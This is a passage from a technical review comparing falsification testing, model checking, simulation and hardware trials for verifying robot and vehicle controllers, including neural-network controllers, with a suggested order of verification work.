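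More episodes would not help with the ramps. An afternoon with a wheelchair user might.

Contests between falsification tools allow far fewer simulations. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) reports that the 2025 contest allowed up to 1,500 simulations per run and ten runs per specification. In a run of 1,500 simulations, random testing would have a 1.5% chance of finding the robot's fall off the kerb, and the guided audit would have a 78% chance. A good score in these contests is evidence that a tool can follow clues, but not that it can find isolated faults.

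### Testing and model checking on the same controllers

The most detailed direct comparison mainly involves conventional control software. *Evaluating Model Testing and Model Checking for Finding Requirements Violations* (2019) compared a testing method, falsification guided by a safety margin, with model checking on 92 requirements for 11 industrial models, including an aircraft autopilot and a pair of liquid tanks. Model checking uses a constraint solver to look for a violation and can sometimes prove that none exists.

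| | Testing | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements the tool could process | 92 | 81 |
| Violations found | 40 | 23 |
| Requirements proved | 0 | 41 |
| Average time | 5.8 minutes per run, 30 runs per requirement | 0.6 seconds per proof, 2.2 seconds per violation |

Testing found every violation that model checking found and 17 more. Five of the extra violations were in the autopilot, which the model checker could not process. The other 12 were in models that it could check for only a limited number of steps, if at all. For the tanks, the checker usually completed about 90 steps, but some violations appeared only after 500 to 1,000 steps.

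Testing did this well only because the researchers repeated each search 30 times. For example, one model decides when to switch an aircraft to autopilot in a hazardous situation, such as when the pilot is not in charge. The checker found six violations in this model, in about 0.2 seconds each, and proved that it meets the other seven requirements. Two of the six violations appeared in only one of the 30 test runs, and none appeared in more than 12. On average, a single run would have found about one of the six.

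Together, the two methods settled 81 of the 92 requirements. Neither method settled the two requirements for the benchmark's one neural network. Testing found no violations, and the checker returned no answer after 33 minutes on one requirement and 14 on the other. Verification tools for networks have improved greatly since 2019, so these results are a poor guide to what current tools can do, but long runs and components that a tool cannot process are still problems.

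### Finding one failure or mapping all of them

Which method takes less computation can depend on whether developers want one example of a failure or a complete map of them all. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a way to map the failures of a camera-guided controller. The method renders the camera's view from each state on a grid and records the network's response. It then computes which states lead to failure, without querying the network again for every possible run.

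Mapping the dangerous starting states took about 6.5 hours. The researchers estimated that simulating a run from every grid state would take 67.5 days. By their own figures of about 100,000 runs at six seconds each, it would take about seven days, which is still about 25 times as long as the mapping. Yet random simulation found an example of one type of failure after an average of 145 runs, or about 15 minutes. A developer who needs a failure to debug can therefore start with simulation, but keeping the machine out of every dangerous starting state requires the map. Such a map is practical only when there are few state variables.

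Verification tools can also be used to search for failures. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trained neural networks to imitate other systems, then looked for failures in these networks with both verification tools and attack algorithms. Neither was clearly better. The reported search times exclude the time spent training the networks, which developers can reuse for later searches.

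### Four analyses of camera-guided taxiing

Researchers have applied several methods to networks that use a camera to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway or runway. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched a simulator for failures of an experimental Boeing system. They found conditions that made the aircraft stray far from the centreline or leave the runway. They ran specialised tests to confirm the causes, then retrained the network on what they had found, which eliminated several types of failure and improved overall performance.

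*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a search for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that leads to failure. The search used network verification tools and found failures that needed more likely disturbances than the failures found by simpler searches.

*SAVER* (2024) instead estimated the probability that a simulated Cessna would be within 1 metre of the centreline after taxiing 100 metres. The aircraft started 5 metres from the line, with random noise in every pixel of its camera images, and the probability fell short of the required 90%.

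A developer could use these three results together with the requirement that Păsăreanu and colleagues derived for a camera network's position estimates. Fremont and colleagues found causes to repair, Julian and colleagues found a plausible sequence of events, and *SAVER* measured how well the aircraft recovered from one starting position. But the groups tested different conditions, so their results cannot show which method misses more failures.

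### When a proof, a simulator and a real robot disagreed

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies three methods to one task and investigates every disagreement about the task's success rate. The robot, BERT 2, hands a table leg to a person and lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. The robot's controller was not learned, but the same comparison would work for a learned one. The strictest requirement was that 95% of handovers succeed.

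| Evidence, in order | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| Formal model | Almost 100% |
| Simulation | 80 of 100 |
| Trials with ten volunteers | 88 of 100 |
| Corrected simulation | 439 of 500 |
| Corrected formal model | 88.0% |

The formal model assumed that the robot never dropped the leg, and the researchers had not considered that it might until they saw it happen in simulation. The simulated robot dropped the leg too often, in 20% of runs, compared with 3 of 100 hardware tests and 2 of the 100 trials with volunteers on the real robot. Most failures in those trials occurred because a sensor did not register the person's pull or hand position.

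Correcting the sensors' error rates in the formal model at first made almost no difference to the predicted success rate. In the model, the robot could take new readings until all the sensors agreed, but the measured error rates applied to whole handovers. When the researchers allowed each sensor one result per handover, the predicted success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding dropped legs to the model reduced it to 88.2%.

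The corrected simulation also exposed a crash in the robot's control software, which occurred once in 500 runs. A fault that rare has only an 18% chance of appearing in 100 trials, and the volunteers never encountered it. Adding the crash to the formal model brought the prediction to 88.0%.

The researchers had used the trials to correct both models, so the three final figures near 88% are not independent measurements, and their close agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. The trials alone give a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 94%, which is enough to reject the hypothesis that the 95% requirement was met. The comparison was most useful for finding the wrong assumptions and the software crash.

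The methods also covered different requirements. The volunteers were always ready to take the leg, so the trials never tested whether the robot would hold on to it if they were not. The simulation tested this 53 times, and the formal model covered every case it could represent. The trials tested a speed limit near people 90 times, but the simulated robot never came close enough to a person for the limit to apply. The robot also broke a limit on its starting speed in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulations. The formal model could not detect this because it did not represent speed.

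Each formal check took about two minutes at most, including the time to build the model. A simulated handover took 69 seconds, so 500 would take nearly ten hours if run one after another. The trials required ten volunteers, ethical approval and a motion-tracking laboratory. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that building several models takes extra work, but starting with the formal checks and simulations showed them what to investigate in the trials.

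*Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter standard for automated cars. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, it would count evidence as corroborated only after someone had tried and failed to refute it. The paper suggests simulating conditions at the edge of a proof's assumptions, and situations where two separately proved rules require different actions. This amounts to auditing the proof, but it is a plan that has not yet been tested.

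Agreement between methods is weak evidence unless one of them could have exposed an error in the other. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, targeted tests and model checking both indicated that a small vehicle met its safety requirements. This agreement is stronger evidence because the tests deliberately put the vehicle in potentially unsafe situations. The model checker worked on a simplified version of the learned policy, so engineers also had to judge whether the simplification had kept the behaviour that mattered.

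### How the methods can supply one another

A counterexample from an audit or an attempted proof can become a permanent test scenario, and developers can train the policy on similar ones. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, searched for situations in which a ship's policy broke traffic rules and added them to its training. The policy then followed the rules more consistently, though the researchers have not yet tested it at sea. Developers should keep some counterexamples out of training and use them to test the retrained policy.

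Auditors can also attack the assumptions of a proof instead of the policy. Suppose a proof assumes that a robot's distance sensor is never wrong by more than half a metre. The auditor can search for lighting, surfaces and weather that produce a larger error. This is often easier than searching for a crash, because the auditor can measure at every moment how close the error is to the half-metre limit.

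Test data can set the bounds for a monitor. If 3,000 independent measurements contain no error above 40 centimetres, testers can say with 95% confidence that such errors occur in less than 0.1% of the conditions they sampled. The monitor can add 40 centimetres to its stopping distance, or more if the auditor finds conditions that make the sensor less accurate. Monitors also provide data for further tests. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robot designed to grasp space debris. Its monitors detected faults that researchers had deliberately introduced. The experiments also revealed requirements that seemed to hold in simulation but conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

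Multiplying two methods' miss rates underestimates the share of faults they both miss when the methods share a limitation. Suppose an audit and a test programme each miss 10% of faults, and both use the same simulator, in which 5% of faults cannot occur. Both methods will miss all of those. Even if their other misses are independent, together they miss about 5.3% of faults, compared with the 1% that multiplying the rates would give. The workshop's report lists how to combine results from different methods as an open question, partly because two methods may not be checking the same property.

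### A suggested order of work

For a small controller that reads its state directly, engineers can try early on to prove that it follows the written rules. The car and aircraft models in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* have four and six state variables, which is a realistic size for such proofs. Engineers might give a verification tool a few minutes per rule, since a quick answer could make a search unnecessary. They then run a guided search on the undecided rules, with episodes much longer than the period the tool could cover. If the search finds no violations, they can return to the proof with smaller starting sets or look for a barrier certificate.

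They then measure sensor errors, delays and forces on the real machine, while an auditor looks for conditions that push these beyond what the proof assumes. Finally, they run random tests on the complete machine to look for faults in the parts the proof left out. The released version needs a monitor for any assumption that could stop being true.

A camera-based vehicle calls for a different order, because no proof can cover everything its camera might record:

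1. Collect rules from the law, drivers' handbooks and people who share the road, including pedestrians and wheelchair users, and turn them into scenarios.
2. Run ordinary simulations and repair the common failures. An adversary would be wasted on faults that appear in a few hundred random runs.
3. Analyse vision and control separately at first. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* describes a method that searches for failures of the controller with a simplified substitute for the vision network. It then looks for errors in the real network, uses them to improve the substitute, and repeats the process.
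4. Add a safeguard with its own sensor, and set its limits from track measurements.
5. Freeze the complete system and give it to an independent auditor, together with its remote staff and their procedures. Repeat the failures on a test track, along with a sample of the simulated passes.
6. Estimate the failure rate of that exact version by random or reweighted testing. This comes last because any repair restarts the count.
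7. After release, monitor for changed conditions, and search each update for situations in which it does worse than the version it replaces.
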